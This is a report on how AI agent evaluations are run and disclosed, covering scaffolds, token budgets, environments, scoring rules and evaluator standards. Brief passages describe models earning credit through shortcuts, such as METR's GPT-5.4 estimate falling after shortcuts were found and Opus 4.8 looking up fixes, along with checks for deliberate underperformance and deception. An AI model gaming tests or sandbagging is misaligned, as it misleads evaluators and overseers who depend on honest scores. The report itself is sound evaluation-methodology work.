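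The guide does not cover agent evaluations. For those, it refers readers to four other documents on matters such as scaffold design and reliability: NIST's unfinished draft, a 2024 protocol from the evaluation organisation METR, the Princeton group's research paper on reliability, and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, which is mainly for people who build benchmarks. Together they offer a lot of information about running agent tests, but none contains a reporting list that the Network's members have agreed on.

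The guide also excludes safeguard testing, and the gap is wider here because it suggests no other reading on the subject. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a malicious email can hijack an agent that manages someone's inbox. Under the guide, the tester would document whether the model's safeguards were on, and the methods and effects of any attempts to bypass them. But it gives no guidance on how many attacks to try, how much effort to put into each or how to report the success rate. STREAM covers attempts to bypass safeguards, but only in tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

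The Network plans to fill part of this gap. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the July guide the Network's first best-practice document and says members will next agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents. It mentions no similar plan for safeguard testing. The announcement also introduces Canadian guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which covers disclosure more broadly, including what evaluators may withhold.

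### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) is more specific about agents than the Network's guide. OpenAI argues that an evaluator should first decide what claim a result is meant to support, because the right scaffold and the evidence to report depend on that claim.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: a system can do tasks of a certain kind | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Scaffold, tools, elicitation guidance, budget, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
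| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance | Tasks, tools, scoring method, scaffold, budget, efficiency or cost, and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: safeguards are sufficient against a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack that the relevant attacker could mount | Behaviour tested, safeguard setting, attack strategy, the scaffold used to carry it out, and budget or effort |

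For agents, OpenAI wants future standards for third-party evaluations to require six kinds of detail, subject to security and confidentiality:

1. The claim the evaluation supports.
2. The content of the tasks, in enough detail to show which skills or failures they test.
3. The tested system, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards.
4. The budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost per success where that applies.
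5. The elicitation methods, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
6. The checks for validity, and how any confirmed problems affected the score.

The hypothetical developer that reported 62% on a software benchmark, using the best of five attempts and a simple scaffold, would have trouble with the first item, because a simple scaffold is unlikely to show the most its model can do and the report includes no rival for a controlled comparison. The developer would also have to add the token and time limits, the safeguard setting and any validity checks.

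Expected cost per success is a helpful addition to the usual lists. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network in 5% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $20. An attacker who can keep trying would pay about $400 on average for a break-in, despite the low success rate. This estimate applies if attempts are independent and failed ones have no other consequences, such as alerting the target.

The validity checks cover five problems: shortcuts that earn credit without the intended work, refusals, contamination (prior exposure to the answers, or access to them during the test), broken tasks, and deliberate underperformance. In an example OpenAI gives, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from shortcuts. A report that gave only the first figure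 would have misled readers, even if it had fully described the scaffold and budget.

The six-part list doesn't explicitly include excluded tasks, the version of the environment, the treatment of crashed attempts or the release of run logs. OpenAI also leaves open how to evaluate whether a model is inclined to misbehave, as opposed to whether it is able to.

OpenAI wrote the playbook for outside evaluators and does not promise to follow the list in its own model reports. It could still publish a score without a token limit or validity checks. The playbook does describe some of the help OpenAI gives evaluators, including guidance on getting the best performance from its models and records of the models' reasoning where evaluators need them to check for deception. METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, have had this access since GPT-5.

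OpenAI's interests also affect its advice. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because users are likely to work with the models that way. That seems reasonable for OpenAI's models, but the playbook also gives Codex's command-line version as an example of a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies. Although anyone can inspect the open-source software, a competitor might reasonably object to being tested on OpenAI's scaffold.

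### What third-party evaluators have agreed

METR (2024) published its example protocol in March 2024 for measuring whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks on their own. The tester improves the agent on one set of tasks, then runs it on a separate set, scores each attempt and combines the results. The computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it.

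The protocol requires testers to do enough elicitation that another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the agent's performance on the final tasks. Someone must also read the log of every attempt that scored below the maximum, to check that the agent failed because of its own limits and not a fault in the task, scoring or scaffold.

METR's example of a combined score shows why a report needs more than the headline number. The protocol groups tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes at level 0 to about a month of work at level 6. Each level covers times four times as long as the one before. The tester adds up the average success rates at all the levels to get L and converts the sum into a time horizon H, in hours:

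$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

Two of METR's illustrative agents have these success rates:

| Typical length of task for a person | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 8 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 32 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 128 hours | 0% | 20% |
| **Time horizon (H)** | **1.7 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

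The second agent has the longer horizon but fails 30% of the eight-minute tasks, compared with 6% for the first. Someone choosing an assistant for short jobs would prefer the first agent, but the second should be the greater concern for someone worried about a month-long cyberattack. Both people need the success rates for each level.

The protocol also allows a tester to repeat the tasks until they are confident that the agent's score is below a danger threshold, with a statistical correction for stopping early. Without that correction, a tester who keeps going until the result looks safe will sometimes get a safe result by luck. A reader can check for this only if the report gives the number of repeats and the stopping rule.

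METR's protocol gives instructions for running a test, but METR didn't turn them into a list of what to publish. It called the protocol, version 0.1, a "beta" and an early working draft.

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the closest thing to a common standard among third-party evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. It cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that should be more widely adopted. The letter also calls for these evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and the terms of the arrangement, but it doesn't specify which details of the method to publish.

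METR, Transluce and SecureBio have already used AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard. It cites AEF-1 when explaining why it tests pre-release models in a form as close as possible to what customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. This helps make the results relevant to the released product, which is also the purpose of STREAM's criterion on model versions.

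Other parts of AEF-1 cover who did the testing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes clauses on financial control and conflicts of interest and argues that they have large loopholes. One question on the standard's checklist is whether any evaluation staff also work for the company they are testing or its direct competitors. It doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or is discussing a job there. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, but the checklist question hadn't required METR to disclose it. A disclosure form for run conditions could have the same weakness if evaluators only have to tick boxes.

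| Document | Date | Status | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | January 2026 | Initial public draft of voluntary guidance | Developers, deployers and third-party evaluators |
| International Network's guide | July 2026 | Completed guidance, not binding | Third-party evaluators |
| OpenAI's playbook | May 2026 | A company's recommendations | Third-party evaluators |
| METR's protocol | March 2024 | Example protocol, version 0.1 | Developers and evaluators |
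| AEF-1 | In use by May 2026 | Voluntary standard with several adopters | Third-party evaluators |

Three of the five documents are mainly for third-party evaluators, although many of the scores people see come from developers' own model reports. An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 accepts some obligations about its own work, but this places none on the developer.

### One scaffold for all, or the best one for each model?

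The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether evaluators should test every model with the same scaffold or give each model the scaffold that suits it best. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B 45% on a shared scaffold, but with the best scaffold testers can find for each, A scores 55% and B 65%. Both comparisons may be accurate, but a buyer who saw only one could choose the wrong model.

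A shared scaffold makes it easier to tell why two models score differently. If each model has its own scaffold, one model's lead might come from the model itself, a better scaffold or an extra three weeks of tuning. Developers also know their own models best and have an incentive to tune them harder than a rival's. An outside evaluator with 20 models to test can't do equally thorough work on all of them, and OpenAI acknowledges that building a custom scaffold for every system and task is currently impractical.

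Consistency over time also matters. METR's time-horizon measurements estimate how long a task can be before an agent's chance of success falls to a set level. The current measurements use the same tasks, scoring method and small group of scaffolds for all the models in a batch. When METR added tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken the effect of the new set-up for progress in AI. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* goes further, proposing that third parties use standardised methods to run all the benchmarks quoted in model releases.

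One argument for testing each model with its best scaffold is that giving every model the same one doesn't necessarily treat them equally. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long cyberattack exercises when the scaffold uses compaction, which preserves important information as the record of the work grows. A shared scaffold without compaction would therefore understate GPT-5.5's ability. The International Network similarly notes that evaluators learn little about what a model could do with a good prompt if they test it with one that works badly for that model.

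Disclosing how an evaluation was run matters most when a low score will be used as evidence of safety. Attackers don't have to use the evaluator's scaffold and will choose whatever works. Even a serious effort at elicitation shows only that a model can do at least this well. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators call a result a lower bound if performance was still improving when they stopped.

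The organisations involved disagree less than these arguments suggest. METR's 2024 protocol has testers adapt the scaffold to each model, while METR uses a few standard scaffolds to measure time horizons, because the two have different purposes. The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but the way models produce their answers can vary with the goal of the test. OpenAI accepts either approach as long as the report labels the claim correctly.

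Labels don't fully resolve the dispute, because many readers will treat any two percentages as a ranking. For comparisons, the most promising compromise is OpenAI's option of a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance, provided evaluators publish the score from each. Readers could then see whether one model still beats another when the scaffold changes. Publishing only each model's best result would hide that information and bring back some of the problems of custom tuning.

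For claims about danger, testing a few standard scaffolds is not enough, and readers need to know how hard the evaluator tried to raise the score. METR asks whether another team could quickly do better. That is a good test, but nobody can apply it to a report that names only the final scaffold. The report would also have to describe which other set-ups the evaluator tried, how much time and money it spent on them, and whether the last few changes were still raising the score.

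## How much do the scaffold, budget and environment change a result?

Changing the scaffold can move an agent's score by 30 points or more, although on some benchmarks it hardly matters. Too small a budget can make a model seem unable to do a task that it can solve. Memory and processor limits usually shift scores by only a few points, but in one test, restricting internet access and hiding the code's edit history lowered two scores by 14 and 21 points. These effects vary so much from task to task that a reader can't correct for an undisclosed condition by subtracting a typical amount.

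### Changing the scaffold

Much of the public evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in 2025. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. The team mostly used other researchers' scaffolds, each written for a particular benchmark. On three benchmarks, it also tried a general-purpose scaffold with the same prompts and tools throughout.

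The specialised scaffolds scored higher than the general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, where they fix bugs in real software. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) puts the widest gap for a single model on the SWE-bench subset at nearly 48 points, or about 24 of the 50 tasks.

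Kapoor and colleagues compared two specialised scaffolds, Browser-Use and SeeAct, on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would have unintentionally favoured one company's models.

The leaderboard team reported a larger reversal in December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold for the benchmark. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it scored 78%.

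| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 beats the newer Opus 4.5 by 9 points with CORE-Agent but loses to it by 36 with Claude Code. The benchmark has only 45 tasks and each figure comes from one run, so the four tasks Opus 4.1 lost in the switch to Claude Code could be chance, but the 16 that Opus 4.5 gained are too many to be. The gains for the two Sonnet models are harder to interpret. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists their CORE-Agent scores under a high reasoning setting and their Claude Code scores without one, so the scaffold may not be the only thing that changed.

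The team isn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. After the team corrected some grading errors, the score with Claude Code rose again, to 95%.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison and registered the hypotheses in advance. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted each of 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds. One scaffold was ReAct, another had the model play a planner, an actor and a rater in turn, and the third had it write a full plan before starting work. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts affected by a software fault that occurred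 only with Anthropic's models.

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. However, the ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Both clearly outscored ReAct, so the tools may account for some of the 28-point gap. This makes the result weaker evidence about how best to organise an agent, but it is still a good warning to readers, because a report that identifies the scaffold only as "ReAct" also leaves out the tools.

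Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true of Claude models on easier questions but not on harder ones. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified that seem to support the prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that the scaffold matters less on tasks that are easy for the model. If so, a small gap between scaffolds on a nearly solved benchmark is weak evidence of how much the scaffold matters on harder tasks.

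The evidence from customer service is more limited. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four scaffolds on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o scored between 40% and 67% depending on the scaffold, a difference of four tasks. The differences between scaffolds were not statistically significant for any single model, although ReAct scored lowest with all three.

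### Which rankings survive a change of scaffold

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later and larger set of the leaderboard's data, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for particular pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone.

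Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking shows why testers can't fix this by adding tasks:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variation that arises because some models suit some tasks better than others, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the equivalent for scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation. There are $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. As testers add tasks, the second and fourth terms in the denominator shrink towards zero, but the third shrinks only if they add scaffolds.

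Even an infinite number of tasks would raise reliability on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153, and would add no more than about 0.10 on any benchmark. These estimates have wide margins of error because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds to compare.

Model rankings varied least between scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, despite the reversal between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The analysis covered 34 models on that benchmark, and one or two can move a long way without changing the overall order much. So even if a benchmark has a good reliability figure, its result for the model a buyer is considering can be badly wrong.

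### Small changes and long tasks

Even a scaffold's name may not identify it well enough. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* compared two versions of a scaffold that differed in one instruction, which encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then told it to carry on. The change in instruction raised scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, but made little difference on Terminal-Bench.

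How the scaffold handles memory matters mostly on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the record of a long attempt eventually exceeds that limit. The scaffold can drop the oldest material, as Starace's did in some runs, or use compaction to keep the parts that matter.

OpenAI reported that compaction improved GPT-5.5's results on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. Compaction would not help with a short bug fix that fits in the context window. Compaction also affects how much of a large budget an agent can use. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the testers provided a compaction tool so that agents could work through up to 50 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window.

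At a minimum, a report should give the scaffold's exact code version, list the tools, and explain what happens when the context window is full. If the code is public, the version covers most of this in one line. Starace also recommends running one alternative scaffold. This could double the cost of a test, though a sample of the tasks would often be enough. Comparing the results would show how much the score depends on the scaffold, which a description of the scaffold can't do.

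### Letting the agent spend more

In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, the version with higher scores also used more tokens, so some of its gain may have come from the extra computation rather than from better instructions.

The best-known result on budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber ranges. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI doesn't say what the 59% is a percentage of. For "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens spent, so the figure is most likely a relative increase in steps, such as from 10 to about 16. It probably doesn't mean that 59% more of the attempts succeeded.

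Models needed a large token budget to complete an entire attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and reports that no model it tested could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a success rate of zero. In later tests with larger budgets, GPT-5.5 finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

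A score that still rises with budget is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. Suppose a tester stops every attempt at 10 million tokens, and the success rate was still climbing between 5 and 10 million. Some of the stopped attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens. If the success rate had been flat since 2 million, a larger budget would probably not have helped, at least with that scaffold.

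AISI and the security company Irregular each tested how far this goes on their private hacking tasks. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled:

$$S(B) \approx S(B_0) + g \log_2 (B/B_0)$$

where $S(B)$ is the success rate at budget $B$, $B_0$ is a starting budget and $g$ is the gain per doubling. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Under the same rule, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens. The rule can't hold forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%.

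A fixed budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the most capable models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, which made the past year's trend about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

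A larger budget doesn't raise scores on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but didn't meaningfully improve them on a benchmark of defensive security work. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

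Even when agents keep improving with larger budgets, their gains may shrink. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving throughout that range, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller gain than the last.

### Reasoning effort

Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract calls this a reduction in most runs, which slightly overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Many of the differences may also be noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6 points across runs with the same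 setup.

This result doesn't contradict AISI's, because the two tested different kinds of budget. For the Claude models, the higher setting allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so a model could think longer about each step but still run out of chances to recover from a mistake. AISI's larger budgets gave agents tens of millions of tokens in which to act, notice mistakes and try again.

Kapoor and colleagues could give the 4,096 figure because they knew the limit for the Claude models. They note that OpenAI does not publish the token budgets behind its reasoning settings. An outside tester can therefore report that a model ran on "high" but not what the token budget was, and can't be sure that "high" means the same budget for two models. The tester can still report how many tokens the agent used. Epoch AI points out that some agent tools also set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways the evaluator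 can't see or correct.

The most useful short disclosure about budget might read: "Limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, including reasoning; average use 6 million; 22% of attempts hit the limit; score 31% at 5 million and 38% at 10 million." The two scores show that performance was still rising with budget, and getting both needn't require another run. *Beyond Success Rate* used logs of completed runs to calculate what the score would have been if each attempt had stopped at a lower spending cap. This works less well if the agent knew its budget.

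### What a solved task costs

Cost per successful solve is the cost of all the attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. It depends on when the tester gives up on an attempt. In this invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task, and the tester works out the results under three spending caps:

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
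|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $10 | 19 | $950 | $50 |
| $50 | 24 | $4,100 | $171 |

With a $2 cap, nearly every attempt stops before the agent makes meaningful progress. With a $50 cap, the agent succeeds most often, but the tester pays for many long attempts that had already gone wrong. The cost per success is lowest at a cap of around $10, so an attacker who could restart freely would abandon each unsuccessful attempt at that point. AISI and Irregular also found that an intermediate cap gave the lowest cost per success on their own difficult tasks. Reporting only the cost at the largest cap would make the attack look more than three times as expensive as it needs to be.

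Cost per solved task can also be calculated across a whole benchmark. The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* show that Opus 4.5 cost $87.16 to run on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code and $168.99 with CORE-Agent. It solved 35 tasks with Claude Code and 19 with CORE-Agent, so each solved task cost about $2.49 and $8.89, respectively. For Opus 4.1, the cost per solved task was about $17 to $18 with either scaffold.

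These costs leave out the discounts companies give for repeated text, so the real bills would be lower. The average cost over a benchmark also doesn't show how much it would cost to solve the tasks the agent failed. To judge a claim about a particular danger, readers need the cost of repeated attempts at the relevant task.

### The computer, the network and the software

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how the computer an agent works on affects its score. The work began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed the container if it used any more, so a brief spike in memory could end an attempt. The leaderboard's system was more lenient.

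Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource settings, from this strict rule to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strict rule, for two reasons.

Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score didn't change by more than chance could explain, since most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because agents were now succeeding with methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for instance, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that does the mathematics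 with basic tools can still pass.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. This threshold seems sensible for coding benchmarks, but nobody has shown that it works for web browsing or hacking.

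Time limits are less well studied. Anthropic says they matter in some set-ups but doesn't say how much. Its engineers also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it. Under a clock-time limit, slower responses would cause more tasks to fail.

Network access can matter much more than memory. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, studied SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects that have already fixed the bugs. It found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the agent had looked up the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' edit histories and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes together, so it is unclear how much of each drop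 came from restricting internet access. Cursor has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks, but its own model lost more than its competitor's.

Other tasks require the agent to look things up, and a broken website counts against it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed all of them, and people checked every disagreement between the models and a sample of the rest. The paper concluded that 15.3% of these failure labels were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the scoring program had rejected a valid answer, and in 4.7% the task or its environment was broken.

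The broken tasks were concentrated in two benchmarks, AssistantBench and OSWorld. On AssistantBench, where agents search the live web, they made up 5 of the 23 failures, with causes such as dead search engines and tests meant to block bots. On OSWorld, they made up 2 of the 57 failures, including one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which runs on business software and checks that software's records directly. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many successes were wrongly scored or what the corrected scores would be.

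Kapoor and colleagues give a much higher figure for environment problems. Agents met at least one, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. The two figures measure different things, because an agent can hit a missing file, work around it and then fail for some other reason. The 40% is better read as a sign of how often agents run into environment problems than as the share of failures those problems cause.

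Scores can change between versions of the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1. The largest gains came on tasks that agents had been failing because of outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions, and several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable. A model that scores higher on 2.1 than its predecessor did on 2.0 may therefore be no better. The benchmark's maintainers now calibrate resource limits with a method that Marten, in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, credits to the engineer who wrote Anthropic's study on resources.

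A short disclosure of the environment could be: "Terminal-Bench 2.1; recommended memory guaranteed, three times that allowed; two-hour limit by the clock; no internet access; 2% of attempts lost to infrastructure errors." Testers should also state whether the agent in a coding test could see the project's later edit history, and when any test on the live web was run. They are most likely to leave out the error rate, but it is also the easiest item to interpret, because a reader who sees that 6% of attempts crashed will know not to make much of a 2-point lead.

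## What should a report say about attempts, excluded tasks and scoring?

The grading method can change an agent's score even after its last run has finished. Suppose the agent handling Mei Davis's return looks up her order twice, then processes the return correctly and tells her both amounts. It passes if the grader checks the final database, but fails if the grader compares its tool calls, one by one, with a reference list that contains only one lookup.

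Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, measured how much such choices affect scores. They rescored saved outputs from earlier evaluations under different reporting rules, so the agents' behavior could not account for the changes.

| Benchmark | What the researchers varied | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short coding tasks) | How the software ran the tests or extracted the answer | 0.6 points |
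| GPQA (science questions) | How the software ran the test or extracted the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Whether a fixed rule or a language model judged the answer | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Whether the grader checked the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | What counted as a pass | 20.9 points |

The MLE-bench change is the largest but probably the least worrying, because stating what counts as a pass is enough to prevent confusion. The same competition entries had a pass rate of 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal.

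τ-bench is a harder case, because all of its graders are meant to judge whether the agent handled the request properly. Changing the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers counted 12 changes of order among leading models.

They also compared two agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, using the same version of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing fix counts as a failure, but by 13.3 if only submitted fixes count. These gaps imply that SWE-agent scored about 23% under the first rule and 26% under the second, while Agentless stayed at about 39%. Leaving out missing answers helps the agent that more often fails to produce one. That may be fair if the tester's server crashed, but not if the agent gave up, so readers need to know how many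 answers are missing and why.

Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as tasks become more complex, because testers have more to decide, such as which output to grade and how to treat partial work. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from six benchmarks, and they could include only benchmarks that already had rival scoring rules.

Scoring can go wrong even on simple tests. According to a footnote on GPQA in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 54% when OpenAI used a model instead of a fixed text pattern to extract the answers, while GPT-4.1's changed by less than a point. A tester who used the text pattern for both would have exaggerated GPT-4.1's lead by about 8 points.

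### What evaluation software leaves out

Masters and colleagues also audited 50 popular code repositories, including evaluation software, benchmarks and tools for training models by reinforcement learning. They checked how a fixed version of each handles failed model calls, grader crashes, unreadable answers, broken environments and runs that end early. None of the 50 shows the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

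The researchers scored 51 entries, counting one repository twice because it handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the code drops broken runs without a visible count. In 11, it includes them in the score without reporting them, and in the other nine it logs them separately from the score. Dropping a broken run usually raises the score, while counting it as a wrong answer lowers it.

The researchers then listed 37 discrepancies in which two codebases or conventions give different figures for success, cost or time. For example, Anthropic counts tokens cached from an earlier call separately from other input, while OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, includes them in the input. The token count for the same call can therefore differ by a factor of two, which can affect the calculated cost of a solved task.

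Some of these 37 cases are weaker evidence than the re-scoring experiments because they differ in more than the reporting rule. The largest gap in success rates, 24.6 points, is between the best and worst prompt templates on a multiple-choice test. Changing the template changes what the model is asked, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of scoring alone. A cost difference of $14.41 is between different benchmarks from the same publisher. The list still shows that conventions vary a lot.

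The audit examined code, not published reports, which is a more important limit for anyone interested in developers' headline claims. Developers do much of their testing with private software. They can also add a count by hand that the software didn't print, as OpenAI has done for tasks it excluded. Some of the 50 repositories are for training models, not for publishing results. So "none of 50" doesn't mean that no developer reports its errors.

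The audit shows that a typical tool's summary gives a score but no error count. The code logs failures somewhere in only nine of the 51 entries, so in most cases there is no visible count to look up either. Reports are therefore likely to omit error counts often, even when the people writing them have nothing to hide.

### Rollout cards

As a remedy, Masters and colleagues propose that testers publish a "rollout card" with each result. ("Rollout" is their word for a run.) The card has three main parts:

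- **The run record** contains the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results that came back, any files it produced, the timing and the final status. If a run crashes, the crash appears in the record as a status.
- **The reporting rule** identifies the procedure behind each published score, with its code, settings or version where available.
- **The drops manifest** lists what the score left out. It covers the rows and fields that the scoring script used, any filters or exclusions, and any detail lost when the tester combined the results.

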